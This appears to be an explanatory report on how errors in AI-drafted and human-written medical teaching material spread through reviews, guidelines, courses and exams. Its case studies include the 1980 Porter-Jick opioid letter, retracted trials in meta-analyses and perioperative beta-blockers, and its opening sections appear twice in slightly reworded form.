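# How AI errors spread through training material for doctors and other professionals

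## How AI-drafted text becomes training material

Doctors, pharmacists and nurses keep studying throughout their careers. They take courses, sit exams and read clinical guidelines, in which expert bodies recommend how to diagnose or treat a condition. Text that teaches professionals in this way is called training material in this report. Training data, by contrast, is the text a developer uses to build an AI system. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people who write training material have increasingly used language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to write first drafts. Text that began this way is AI-drafted, even if an editor later reworked it.

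An error in AI-drafted course material can reach everyone who takes the course. It can also pass, changed or unchanged, into later texts based on the course, which is usually called error propagation. Human authors passed on errors long before AI existed. Nearly all the research concerns medicine, and there is little evidence on how errors spread through courses and exams for lawyers and engineers.

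### Why a model can be fluent and wrong

A language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, then adds one of the likelier ones. These probabilities come from patterns in the training data, and developers later adjust them with further training on answers that people or automated graders rated highly. This process does not by itself check whether a sentence is true.

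A language model writes by predicting likely text, and for well-known facts the likeliest continuation is usually true. Errors become more likely where the training data has little on a subject. References in medical papers all share one form (surname, initials, title, journal, year), so a model can produce a perfectly formatted reference to a paper that doesn't exist. A fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources is called a hallucination. Hallucinations read as smoothly as the correct sentences beside them, without the clumsiness that often shows a human author is out of their depth.

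Many medical tools now search for documents first and write from what they find. OpenEvidence, a search tool for American doctors, rejects answers that it cannot link to a source. This should reduce made-up claims, but it does less to prevent misreadings of sources. In *OpenEvidence*, Paragi (2026) warned readers at four Louisiana health systems that a citation can be present without being accurate or applicable.

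### From study to patient

A medical finding usually passes through several texts before it changes treatment. Researchers publish a study. Other researchers use a stated method to gather all the studies on the question into a systematic review, and often pool the numbers in a meta-analysis. A panel of experts turns the reviews into a guideline. Courses and exams cover what the guideline recommends, clinicians learn it, and patients receive the treatment. Each group has to trust the one before because nobody has time to redo the work. A guideline typically rests on 5 to 15 systematic reviews and takes more than 60 weeks to develop, according to MDedge's *Large Language Models Cut Time, Cost of Guideline Development*.

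AI now plays a part in every one of these steps, though much more in some than in others. For the studies themselves, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) tracked 379 words, including "delves", that became markedly more common after ChatGPT appeared. It projected the earlier trend forward and treated any use above it as a sign of AI help. By December 2025, 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed such signs. That figure doesn't measure how many papers a model drafted, because a few AI-polished sentences are enough to put a paper in that group, and some authors may simply have picked up the chatbots' vocabulary. I would look instead at which parts of a paper AI helped write.

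## How AI-drafted text becomes training material

Doctors, pharmacists and nurses study throughout their careers by taking courses, sitting exams and reading clinical guidelines, in which expert bodies recommend how to diagnose or treat a condition. Training material is text that teaches people in this way, whereas training data is the text that developers use to build an AI system. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, writers of training material have increasingly used language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to help draft it. A text is AI-drafted if a model wrote most of the first draft, even if an editor later reworked it.

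An error in AI-drafted course material can reach everyone who takes the course. People who later write texts based on the course can also repeat the error, either unchanged or in a new form. This is usually called error propagation, and human authors passed on errors in the same way long before AI existed. Nearly all the research concerns medicine, and there is little evidence on how errors spread through courses and exams for lawyers and engineers.

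### Why a model can be fluent and wrong

A language model writes text one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of one. It computes a probability for every possible next piece based on the text so far, adds one of the likelier ones, and repeats. The probabilities come from patterns in the training data, and developers then adjust them by training the model further on answers that people or automated graders rated highly. This process does not by itself check whether a sentence is true.

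A language model writes by predicting a likely continuation of the text, and for well-known facts the likeliest continuation is usually true. Errors are more likely where the training data is thin. References in medical papers all share one form (surname, initials, title, journal, year), so a model can produce a correctly formatted reference to a paper that nobody wrote. The false sentence reads as smoothly as the true one beside it, without the clumsiness that often shows when a human author doesn't know the subject. A hallucination is a fluent statement, written by a model, that is false or unsupported by its sources.

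Many medical tools now search for documents and write from what they find. OpenEvidence, a search tool for American doctors, rejects answers that it cannot link to a source. This should reduce made-up claims, but it does less to prevent misreadings. Paragi (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, warned readers at four Louisiana health systems that a citation can be present without being accurate or applicable.

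### From study to patient

A medical finding usually passes through several texts before it changes how patients are treated. Researchers publish a study. Other researchers write a systematic review, which uses a stated method to collect all the studies on a question, and often pool the numbers in a meta-analysis. A panel of experts turns the reviews into a guideline. Course authors and exam boards teach clinicians what the guideline recommends, and clinicians treat patients accordingly. Each group of writers has to trust the one before because nobody has time to redo the work. A guideline typically rests on 5 to 15 systematic reviews and takes more than 60 weeks to produce, according to MDedge's *Large Language Models Cut Time, Cost of Guideline Development*.

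AI now plays a part in all of these steps, but a much larger one in some than in others. To measure its use in the studies themselves, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tracked 379 words, including "delves", that became markedly more common after ChatGPT appeared. They projected the earlier trend forward and treated any excess as a sign of AI help. By December 2025, 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed such signs. That figure does not measure how many papers a model drafted, because a few polished sentences can put a paper in that group, and some authors may have picked up the chatbots' vocabulary. Where the help appears within a paper is more informative. In passages of equal length, they estimated AI use at 68% for Discussion sections, where researchers explain what their results mean and for whom,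 and 32% for Methods sections.

Systematic reviews use AI mostly to sort papers rather than to write. Abogunrin, Liu and Zerbini (2026), in *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS*, counted 134 uses of AI in 111 health reviews, including 88 in screening titles and abstracts and 21 in extracting data. But Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues (2026), in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews*, examined 188 reviews that disclosed AI use in a formal statement and found that 92% used the tools solely for writing up. Data extraction is a rarer use than screening, but a riskier one. Models have left out outcomes and made up numbers at this stage. One wrong input seldom makes the average in a meta-analysis look odd, and *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* warns that such errors can pass undetected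 into the pooled result.

Guideline panels are more guarded. *AI in Guidelines*, the Australian National Health and Medical Research Council's summary of a 2026 workshop, reports that guideline developers acknowledged their colleagues already use AI, chiefly for repetitive tasks such as screening and summarising, and wanted all AI output treated as a draft. Sometimes AI also influences what a guideline covers. *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Development of Health Guideline Questions* reports that the panel for the 2024 ARIA guidelines on hay fever and asthma settled on 39 questions with AI support, including 6 that its members had not initially thought of.

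Exam boards constantly need new questions, and some are using AI to write them. The American Board of Obstetrics and Gynecology's *Artificially Generated Items* (2026) describes a private model that turns the board's oral exam material into multiple-choice questions for new specialists and those renewing their certificates. The American Board of Family Medicine is adding AI-written questions to the platform its doctors use to test themselves, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models to Advance Certification, Physician Learning, and Diagnostic Excellence*.

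### How many course providers and clinicians use AI

Qualified professionals take continuing education (CE) courses to keep their knowledge current. The best figures on how CE staff use AI come from a yearly survey of members of the Alliance for Continuing Education in the Health Professions, an American association. *How CME/CPD Professionals Are Implementing AI* (Bowser, Judkins and Chahal, 2026) reports that 95% of the 199 people who answered in late 2025 used AI in their work, up from about 51% two years earlier. About 46% used it daily, and 82.4% of those whose job includes writing content used it for that. People interested in AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, so the true share may be lower, but the same bias would have been present in 2023 and cannot easily explain the rise. The article also discloses that Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, produced its preliminary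 drafts.

*Exploring AI integration in continuing pharmacy education* (Murry, Catledge and colleagues, 2026) reports on two surveys, from 2023 and 2025, that the US accreditor for pharmacy education sent to every continuing education provider it accredits. In 2023, 39 of 260 providers replied (15%), and in 2025, 46 of 262 did (17.6%). The number with an AI policy rose from one (2.6% of those who replied) to 17 (37%). Providers commonly used AI to polish wording, write titles and learning objectives, draft test questions, and work out what pharmacists need to learn. Because more than four in five providers did not reply, these percentages may not hold for many others. The replies do show that some providers use AI on the substance of courses, since test questions teach learners which answers are right.

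Clinicians often skip the course and ask a model directly. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US doctors in early 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who answered the question on uses, 39% had AI summarise research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. AI text also went directly into patient care, with 30% using it to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. The AMA's broader headline figure of 81% adds the 9% who were unsure what their practice offers to the 72% who reported a use. British family doctors reported less use. In *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, 25% of 1,005 respondents used generative AI in their practice.

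### Invented, distorted and outdated errors

An invented error, such as a made-up dose or a reference to a paper that does not exist, has no basis at all. *Lessons Learned in Evaluating Generative Artifical Intelligence (AI) for Clone Item Development* (Wang, Price and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the American Board of Family Medicine used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write exam questions. Invented or inaccessible references appeared in 22 of 25 questions. Anyone who tries to look up the source has a fair chance of exposing this kind of error.

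A distorted error starts from a true finding and states it too broadly. Suppose a trial shows that a drug prevents strokes in adults under 65 with high blood pressure, and a course slide states that the drug prevents strokes. The reference is genuine and the trial did find a benefit, so a reviewer has to open the paper and compare the patients studied with those the slide's claim covers. The slide omits a hedge, a word or clause that limits a claim. Each step from study to course makes hedges more likely to be cut, because a recommendation is shorter than a review and a slide is shorter than a recommendation. Even if each writer is honest and cuts only a little, the result can be a claim that none of the original researchers would endorse.

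Some errors in AI-drafted text are outdated advice that was once correct. Training data includes decades of medical writing, and it may contain more of the old advice than of the advice that replaced it. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, built 512 questions where the medical consensus had changed and found that all eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge. Giving a model the new guideline reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully applied only 77.9%, though many of the incomplete answers were still clinically correct. In a smaller model that Zeng and colleagues examined closely,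 old content survived more often when a revision changed the strength of a recommendation or the patients it covers than when it added new advice. Changes to strength or patient group alter only a few words, and a reviewer who learned the old version may well miss them too.

### One thousand answers or one course

Suppose 1,000 clinicians each ask a model the same clinical question, and each answer independently has a 2% chance of being wrong. On average, 20 clinicians get a wrong answer. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4, so the number will very likely be between 10 and 30. Now suppose all 1,000 instead take the same course, which has a 2% chance of being wrong on this point. The average is still 20, but the standard deviation is about 140, because either all 1,000 learn the error or none do.

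If ten doctors reach their answers independently and one is wrong, there is an 83% chance that the other nine are all right, and somebody is likely to object when they talk. If all ten learned the wrong answer from the same course, they agree, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

Real answers are less independent than this. Many clinicians use the same few tools. In the British survey, 71% of the doctors who used generative AI used ChatGPT. OpenEvidence says more than 40% of American doctors use it daily, though Paragi notes that there is no published method for this figure. Different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate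 the models were, the more their errors coincided. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models agreed on the wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model.

Those studies compare which wrong answers different models give. The example instead needs the correlation ρ between one clinician's answer being wrong and another's. If every pair has the same correlation, the standard deviation becomes √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 × (1 + 999ρ)). This gives 4 at ρ = 0, as before, and 140 at ρ = 1, as with the shared course. Even a correlation of 0.1, an invented value, gives about 44. The real difference between private answers and a course is therefore smaller than the simple example suggests, perhaps much smaller. Some difference should remain, since doctors word their questions differently and ask about different patients, while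 a course gives everyone the same sentence.

The course also has an advantage, because a provider can pay an expert to check one text and can correct it in one place, whereas nobody can check 1,000 private answers. If the expert catches half of the errors, the average number of misled clinicians falls from 20 to 10. Whether shared material is safer on average depends on how often review catches errors, but any error it misses still misleads everyone who takes the course.

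### A rough estimate of the people misled

For one possible error in one course, the expected number of people misled is a product of five factors:

learners × chance of the error in the draft × chance that review misses it × chance that a learner adopts it × share of those learners whom a correction never reaches

All the values in this table are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Factor | Invented value | Running result |
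|---|---|---|
| Learners who take the course | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of the error in the draft | 5% | 500 |
| Chance that review misses it | 40% | 200 |
| Chance that a learner adopts it | 50% | 100 |
| Share whom a correction never reaches | 80% | 80 |

The result of 80 is an average over many such courses. The error reaches nobody in 98% of them and permanently misleads 4,000 people in the other 2% (5% × 40%).

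Only the number of learners is easy to find. The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) in the United States publishes yearly totals. It counted 242,511 educational activities and 57.5 million learner interactions in 2025 (*Sustaining Trust and Expanding Reach*, ACCME, 2026). A person who takes three courses is counted three times. Recorded and written courses, which stay available after release, drew 65% of the interactions. They averaged about 355 interactions each, compared with 57 for live courses. The average was much higher, about 59,000, for 62 programmes that reward clinicians for looking things up online.

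It is much harder to see whether learners adopt an error. According to ACCME, 74% of activities measured what learners knew, but only 39% measured how they performed and 12% measured patients' health. A knowledge test won't catch an error if the test writer worked from the same faulty draft, because the answer key will treat the error as correct. ACCME's *Guidance on the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) encourages providers to try AI for both drafting content and writing assessments, subject to human review.

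The estimate is probably too low. It multiplies averages, but the errors that reviewers miss may be the plausible ones that learners adopt most readily. It leaves out learners who receive a correction, though they may have treated patients wrongly for months before then. It also covers only one course. If someone copies the sentence into another course, more learners will see it, and a correction to the original may never reach them.

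## The 1980 letter used to teach that opioids rarely cause addiction

Medical teaching spread distorted claims long before chatbots existed. In the 1990s and 2000s, many American doctors learned from papers, courses and sales representatives that people who took opioids for pain rarely became addicted. Opioids are strong painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone, and an older name for them is narcotics. Much of the support came from Porter and Jick's *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics* (1980), a single paragraph in the New England Journal of Medicine.

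Jane Porter and Hershel Jick worked for a drug surveillance programme at Boston University Medical Center. They had files on 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one opioid. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction and considered one major. In their five-sentence letter, they concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no such history.

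Four cases in 11,882 patients is about 1 in 3,000, but that figure is rough because Porter and Jick did not state how many of the 11,882 had no history of addiction. They also left out the doses, the length of treatment, how they defined addiction and how anyone had checked for it. A hospital patient may need an opioid for a few days, whereas someone with a bad back may take one for years, so a count from hospital files is little help in judging the risk of long-term use. In an Associated Press report carried by CBS News, Jick said the letter concerned short hospital treatment and had no bearing on long-term use outside hospital. Wikipedia's article on the letter cites a 2003 newspaper interview in which Jick said the study did not follow patients after they went home.

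### How later authors cited the letter

Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017), in *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, found 608 citations of the letter between its publication and 30 March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each citing paper portrayed the letter's conclusions, adapting an existing scheme for classifying citations. They also checked whether each paper mentioned that the letter's patients were in hospital. For comparison, 11 other stand-alone letters published in the same journal at about the same time had a median of 11 citations.

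Of the 608 papers that cited the letter, 439 (72.2%) used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids. That was barely a misquotation, since Porter and Jick had concluded something close to it. The more damaging problem is that 491 papers (80.8%) did not mention that the patients were in hospital. At least 322 papers (439 + 491 − 608), more than half of the total, did both.

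Some authors went further. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reprints several examples that Leung and colleagues had collected.

| Year | What the citing authors wrote | What they changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | The letter was about pain in cancer patients | Added a diagnosis that Porter and Jick never mentioned |
| 1998 | Pain patients with no history of abuse are "literally at no risk for addiction" | Turned "rare" into "never" |
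| 2002 | There is "no evidence" of addiction when doctors prescribe opioids for pain | Dropped the four cases and the condition about past addiction |
| 2014 | "Medical opioid addiction is very rare", with four cases in 11,882 | Kept the numbers and dropped both the hospital and the condition about past addiction |

These authors may have made their mistakes independently. The 1994 mistake was an invention, while the others left out limits that Porter and Jick had stated. The letter's claim applied only to hospital patients with no history of addiction, and omitting those limits makes it far more useful to someone arguing for opioids in chronic pain. The letter's title includes neither limit, so an author who took the reference from another paper's list without opening the letter would have seen only the broad claim. Anyone who then relied on that author would not have seen the limits either.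 Checking that the reference existed would not have helped, because the letter was real and appeared in a leading journal. Language models also drop limits when they summarise research.

### From journals into courses and campaigns

Lawsuits against opioid companies have put millions of their internal documents into a public archive. In *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) searched the archive for the titles of 15 papers, including Porter and Jick's letter, that supported five inaccurate claims about opioids. They found 3,666 documents that cited these papers. That total covers all 15 papers, so it does not show how many documents cited the letter.

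The documents included continuing education modules for doctors and nurses, most of them sponsored by opioid companies or supported by their educational grants. Pain-management textbooks had used some of the 15 papers to support the same claims, and companies had used them in presentations to train their sales staff. Purdue Pharma, which made the slow-release oxycodone tablet OxyContin, gave its sales force a template letter for doctors who were worried about addiction. The template cited Porter and Jick and misstated how long their patients had been on opioids. An application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for Roxicodone, another oxycodone product, listed the 1980 letter as a reference but didn't discuss it in the text.

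Purdue also claimed in the 1990s that being in pain protects people from misusing opioids. According to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*, the company relied on two studies that suggested an addiction risk below 1%. One was the 1980 letter, and the other reported no addiction among 10,000 burn patients. Burn patients are also a poor guide to the risk for people who take opioids for arthritis.

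Purdue Pharma's *Medical Education Resource Catalog* (2003) gives an idea of how much teaching the company could distribute. It offered a 78-slide course on new pain standards from the body that accredits American hospitals, and doctors, nurses and pharmacists could earn credit for it. Pharmacists could also take *Treating Chronic Nonmalignant Pain: Issues and Misconceptions*. Other courses covered assessing addiction and preventing illegal resale. Several entries name an outside foundation as sponsor and Purdue as the source of an "unrestricted educational grant". The entries describe topics and credits, but they don't show what any particular course taught about risk. The documents that Gupta and colleagues examined are better evidence of that.

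Many of the people spreading the message had no product to sell. Doctors had good reason to think they were undertreating pain, and in 1996 the American Pain Society campaigned for pain to count as a "fifth vital sign", alongside pulse and temperature. Purdue joined in with a newsletter called *Partners Against Pain* and a handbook on meeting the hospital standards. Gupta and colleagues found organisations outside the industry making the same claims and citing the same papers. In 2014, for example, a network of clinicians who treat homeless people advised its members to rule out "pseudoaddiction" before diagnosing a substance use disorder. The term, which originated in a report on one patient, describes behaviour that looks like addiction but supposedly comes from untreated pain. *Pseudoaddiction* (Greene and Chambers, 2015) found 224 articles that discussed the idea by 2014, none of which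 had tested it empirically.

### Whether the letter changed prescribing

Leung and colleagues wrote that they "believe" the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by calming doctors' fears. Their method cannot test this, because a citation count only measures what authors wrote, and citations can follow a trend as well as cause it. Citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin went on sale. But a new drug and rising prescriptions also lead to more papers about opioids, whose authors need a source on addiction. The comparison with 11 other letters doesn't solve this problem unless interest in their subjects grew just as fast.

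Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, thought the letter "in isolation" was unlikely to have had a profound effect on care. They saw it as typical of how drug companies and others influenced doctors. Gupta and colleagues state that their methods do not measure any effect on prescribing.

Opioid prescribing also rose for other reasons. *OxyContin Abuse and Diversion* (2003), by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), reported that Purdue launched OxyContin during a national debate about undertreated pain and greatly enlarged its sales force. From the start, the company promoted the drug to family doctors for arthritis and injuries as well as cancer. Neither the industry nor the federal government had guidelines on promoting prescription drugs at the time. Sales passed $1 billion in both 2001 and 2002. Use of a competing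 opioid, Duragesic, also shifted away from cancer. Between 1997 and 2002, the share of its prescriptions written for other pain rose from 46% to 72%, according to GAO figures reprinted in Drug Policy Facts' *Prescriptions for OxyContin and Other Opioids*. Purdue's promotion of OxyContin is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change, though a belief that all opioids were safer than doctors had thought might explain more of it. American Medical News (2004) noted that the GAO had not linked Purdue's promotion to abuse or illegal resale of the drug, but whether the promotion raised prescribing is a separate question.

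The companies acted as though such evidence mattered. Purdue wrote its template to answer worried doctors, which makes sense only if it expected their worry to reduce prescriptions and a journal reference to reassure them. The FDA concluded that two of Purdue's promotional videos appeared to make unsubstantiated claims and to minimise OxyContin's risks. Doctors could get the first video for about three years, during which Purdue did not submit it for FDA review. In 2007, the drug's manufacturer and three executives pleaded guilty to federal charges that they had misled regulators, doctors and patients about addiction.

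This evidence makes it likely that misleading teaching and marketing increased prescribing, but it does not show how much of the increase was due to the letter. None of these studies compares doctors who learned the claim from a course with similar doctors who did not. I suspect the letter made an existing message more respectable but was replaceable, since Purdue would still have had the burn study to cite.

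### The journal's warning in 2017

On 31 May 2017, more than 37 years after publishing the letter, the New England Journal of Medicine placed an editor's note above it. The note warns readers, "for reasons of public health", that other authors had "heavily and uncritically cited" the letter as evidence that addiction is rare. Retraction Watch wrote in *NEJM issues unusual warning for readers about 1980 letter on opioid addiction* that it had never seen a note of this type. The journal was judging how others had used the letter, not the letter's merits. A retraction would have made little sense, because nobody had shown that Porter and Jick's numbers were wrong. Approving citations had already become much less common by the time the note appeared.

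Only people who open the letter see the note. *The opioid epidemic*, a review published that November, reported that the four patients had developed addiction after leaving hospital, which Porter and Jick never wrote. People describing the scandal have made mistakes too. The Associated Press story began with nearly 40,000 patients who were "given powerful pain drugs", more than three times the true number. Rutgers' *The Four-Sentence Letter Behind the Rise of Oxycontin* reports two cases of addiction instead of four, and the letter has five sentences, not the four in the title.

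Leung and colleagues' correction has also lost its hedge in later accounts, just as the claim it corrects lost its limits. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets That It Fed The Opioid Crisis* reported that, according to their article, misrepresentations of the letter "led to a dramatic increase" in prescribing, although it quoted their more careful wording just below. By 2025, *Pain Medication in Chronic Low Back Pain* was describing the letter, without qualification, as an "opinion paper" and a "significant catalyst" of the crisis.

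Journals do not always add a warning when critics ask for one. In 2000, the journal now called JAMA Internal Medicine published a Purdue-funded trial of oxycodone in 133 people with osteoarthritis. The paper concluded that withdrawal symptoms were rare, but settlement documents from 2007 show that Purdue knew a year before publication of eight participants with possible withdrawal symptoms. Retraction Watch's *JAMA journal won't retract oxycodone paper despite author request* (2026) reports that the journal has refused to retract the paper because it found no fabrication or falsification in the published article. One surviving author who had asked for retraction changed his mind and now calls the manuscript accurate. The paper has 247 citations and, according to the people petitioning against it, appears in at least two clinical guidelines.

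### Claims that specialists went on defending

Authors misused Porter and Jick's letter for years partly because few of them checked it. But some medical claims survive even after large, well-known trials have contradicted them. In *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature*, Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007) studied three claims from observational research, which compares people who already take a substance with people who don't. People who take vitamins, for example, may be healthier for other reasons. Randomised trials deal with this problem by assigning the substance by chance, and they failed to find the claimed benefit in all three cases. Tatsioni and colleagues read papers that cited the original research and rated each as favourable, equivocal or unfavourable to the claim.

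| Claim | Original research | Contradicting trials | Citing papers still favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin E prevents heart disease | 1993 | 2000 | 50% in 2005 (28 of 56) |
| Beta-carotene prevents cancer | 1981 | 1994–1996 | 62.5% in 2006 (10 of 16) |
| Oestrogen prevents Alzheimer's disease | 1996 | 2004 | 61.7% in 2006 (29 of 47) |

The two vitamin E studies had found roughly 40% fewer heart attacks and similar events among people who took the vitamin. HOPE, the most-cited trial against the claim, found no benefit, with a risk 1.05 times that of the comparison group. The share of favourable papers fell from 77% in 1997 to 57% in 2001 and 50% in 2005, while the share of unfavourable ones rose from 2% to 34%.

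These percentages probably exaggerate how many researchers still believed the claims, because people who cite an old study often do so to support it. So Tatsioni and colleagues also sampled 29 papers from 2005 that cited HOPE. Only 6 were favourable to vitamin E, though fewer than half (12) were clearly unfavourable. Interest in the original studies was also fading. By 2006, their yearly citations had dropped to 20% of the peak, compared with 55% for everything the same journal published in 1993.

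Support lasted longest among specialists. After adjusting for the year and for whether authors cited HOPE, Tatsioni and colleagues found that the odds of a favourable view of vitamin E were about 12 times lower in general medical journals than in other journals. Every beta-carotene paper and all but two of the oestrogen papers appeared in specialty journals. This is a problem for course writers, who naturally look for expert opinion in the specialist literature.

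Defenders of vitamin E objected that some trials had used a synthetic form, enrolled patients whose disease was too advanced, or stopped too soon. Tatsioni and colleagues accepted that some of these objections might be valid, but thought that the number of them also suggested a belief "defended at all cost". Defenders of beta-carotene offered hardly any counterarguments. A decade after the trials contradicted the claim, nine of the ten favourable papers cited none of them, so a course author who relied on one of those nine would have had no hint that the contradictory trials existed.

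## Retracted trials that remain in reviews and guidelines

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper it has published, and the strongest correction it can make. Journals have retracted more than a thousand clinical trials, mostly because of problems with the data. By the time a journal retracts a trial, other researchers may have copied the trial's numbers into a meta-analysis. The journal attaches the retraction notice to the trial, but the average in the meta-analysis stays the same until somebody recalculates it.

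The VITALITY study by Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, is the best measurement of how far results from retracted trials spread. The researchers began with 1,330 retracted randomised trials in humans and used Google Scholar and Scopus to find later papers that cited them. Among more than 82,000 citations, they found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled a retracted trial's results with others. Two groups of trained volunteers independently copied out the data behind each meta-analysis. The researchers reproduced the published result to check that they had the right numbers and method, then removed the retracted trials and repeated the calculation. They managed this for 3,902 of 4,095 meta-analyses.

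| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect (the treatment went from looking better than the alternative to looking worse, or the reverse) | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance (whether chance could easily explain the result, by the usual test) | 16.0% |
| Direction or significance | 20.6% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

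About four in five meta-analyses therefore kept both their direction and their significance. Only 312 of the 1,330 retracted trials were included in a meta-analysis. Xu and colleagues' estimate that one retracted trial affects about three reviews is an average for those 312.

Prescrire International's *Retracted articles continue to do harm* (2026) describes a smaller study of 61 reviews from the most-cited medical journals. Journals had corrected or retracted only 11 of them. The other 50 contained 166 affected meta-analyses, and removing the retracted trials changed the significance of 11% of these. The editorial also reports that about 25% of the VITALITY meta-analyses changed direction or significance. This figure apparently comes from adding 8.4% to 16.0%, which double-counts the meta-analyses that changed in both ways.

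### How one trial can tip a small meta-analysis

A meta-analysis is a weighted average of trial results. If three genuine trials each show that a drug lengthens hospital stays by 1 day, and a fabricated trial shows that it shortens them by 5 days, the pooled result with equal weights is (1 + 1 + 1 − 5) / 4 = −0.5, so the drug appears to shorten stays by half a day. Without the fabricated trial, the result is +1. With 19 genuine trials and the fabricated one, it is (19 − 5) / 20 = +0.7, which is too low but in the right direction.

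Removing the fabricated trial changes the result by w × (h − r), where w is that trial's share of the total weight, h is the average of the genuine trials and r is the fabricated result. Here h − r is 6 days, so the change is 1.5 days when the fabricated trial is one of four equally weighted trials and 0.3 days when it is one of twenty.

Real meta-analyses usually give more weight to larger trials because their results are more precise, and someone who fabricates a trial can make it as large as they like. If the fabricated trial had four times the weight of each honest one, it could reverse even the larger meta-analysis: (19 − 20) / 23 = −0.04.

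The VITALITY results fit this pattern. The odds that a result would change direction were 2.6 times as high in meta-analyses of 10 trials as in those of 20 or more. Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% vs. 8.0%). Side effects are usually rarer than benefits and fewer trials report them, so a retraction is more likely to undermine what a course teaches about a drug's safety than about its benefits.

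### How retracted papers reach guidelines

Xu and colleagues then selected 218 meta-analyses, from 68 reviews, whose conclusions would change substantially without the retracted trials. They found 157 guideline documents, including consensus and position statements, that used evidence from those reviews. They also counted a meta-analysis as changed if journals had retracted every trial in it. This was true of 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, so many of the 218 may have lost all their evidence rather than had their conclusions reversed.

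A guideline that cites a distorted review does not necessarily give bad advice. One of the 68 reviews compared droperidol with granisetron, another drug for nausea after surgery. Its 19 trials favoured granisetron, but only 3 remain once the retracted trials are removed, and these show no clear difference. A 2014 guideline from the Society for Ambulatory Anaesthesia cited the review without using that result. But the guideline also called the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established considering the huge amount of clinical data available". The review had also pooled eight trials on whether droperidol causes dizziness, and journals have retracted all eight.

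*Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines* (Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer, 2025) reports a search of 20,553 guidelines for retracted papers of any kind. It found 487 guidelines with a total of 596 references to papers that were retracted after the guidelines cited them. The guideline writers could not have known about these retractions when they cited the papers, although the guidelines could have been updated later.

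Citing a paper after its retraction is harder to excuse. Besançon and colleagues found 179 guidelines that cited a paper within five years of its retraction and 107 that cited one more than five years afterwards, with 330 such references in all. They report these counts as 37% and 22% of the 487, so the 487 may be the total for every kind of citation rather than a separate group. Even if it is the total, it is only 2.4% of the guidelines they searched.

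They also read a random sample of 42 citations made after the cited paper was retracted. None acknowledged the retraction, and only two expressed any doubt about the paper. They found no retraction notice for four of the 42, which suggests errors in the retraction database. Because only 38 cases were confirmed, the true share of citations that mention the retraction could still be as high as about 8%. Most of the citations gave background or supported a claim or recommendation.

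### Beta-blockers before surgery

Neither study traced how the evidence affected patients, but researchers have tried to do that for beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart and lower blood pressure. Surgery strains the heart, and doctors hoped a short course of beta-blockers would prevent heart attacks during and after operations.

In 1999, Don Poldermans of Erasmus University in Rotterdam and colleagues published DECREASE I, the first of six DECREASE studies. The trial randomised 112 high-risk patients who needed surgery on their blood vessels. According to *Assessment and Management of Ischaemic Heart Disease in Non-Cardiac Surgery*, 3.4% of those given a beta-blocker died of heart disease or had a heart attack, compared with 34% of the others. The researchers stopped the trial early because the benefit looked so large. *Quantity Over Quality* describes how American organisations then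 made the use of beta-blockers before surgery a measure of hospital quality.

A much larger trial, POISE, found the opposite in 2008. Of its 8,351 patients, 3.1% of those on a beta-blocker died, compared with 2.3% of those on a placebo. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) nevertheless gave beta-blockers its strongest recommendation, class I, for high-risk surgery and for patients with known coronary heart disease. Poldermans chaired the guideline panel. *Guidelines for pre-operative cardiac risk assessment and perioperative cardiac management* (Poldermans, Bax and colleagues, 2009) suggested that POISE had used too high a dose without building up to it. It also relied on DECREASE IV to recommend the drugs, less strongly, for medium-risk surgery.

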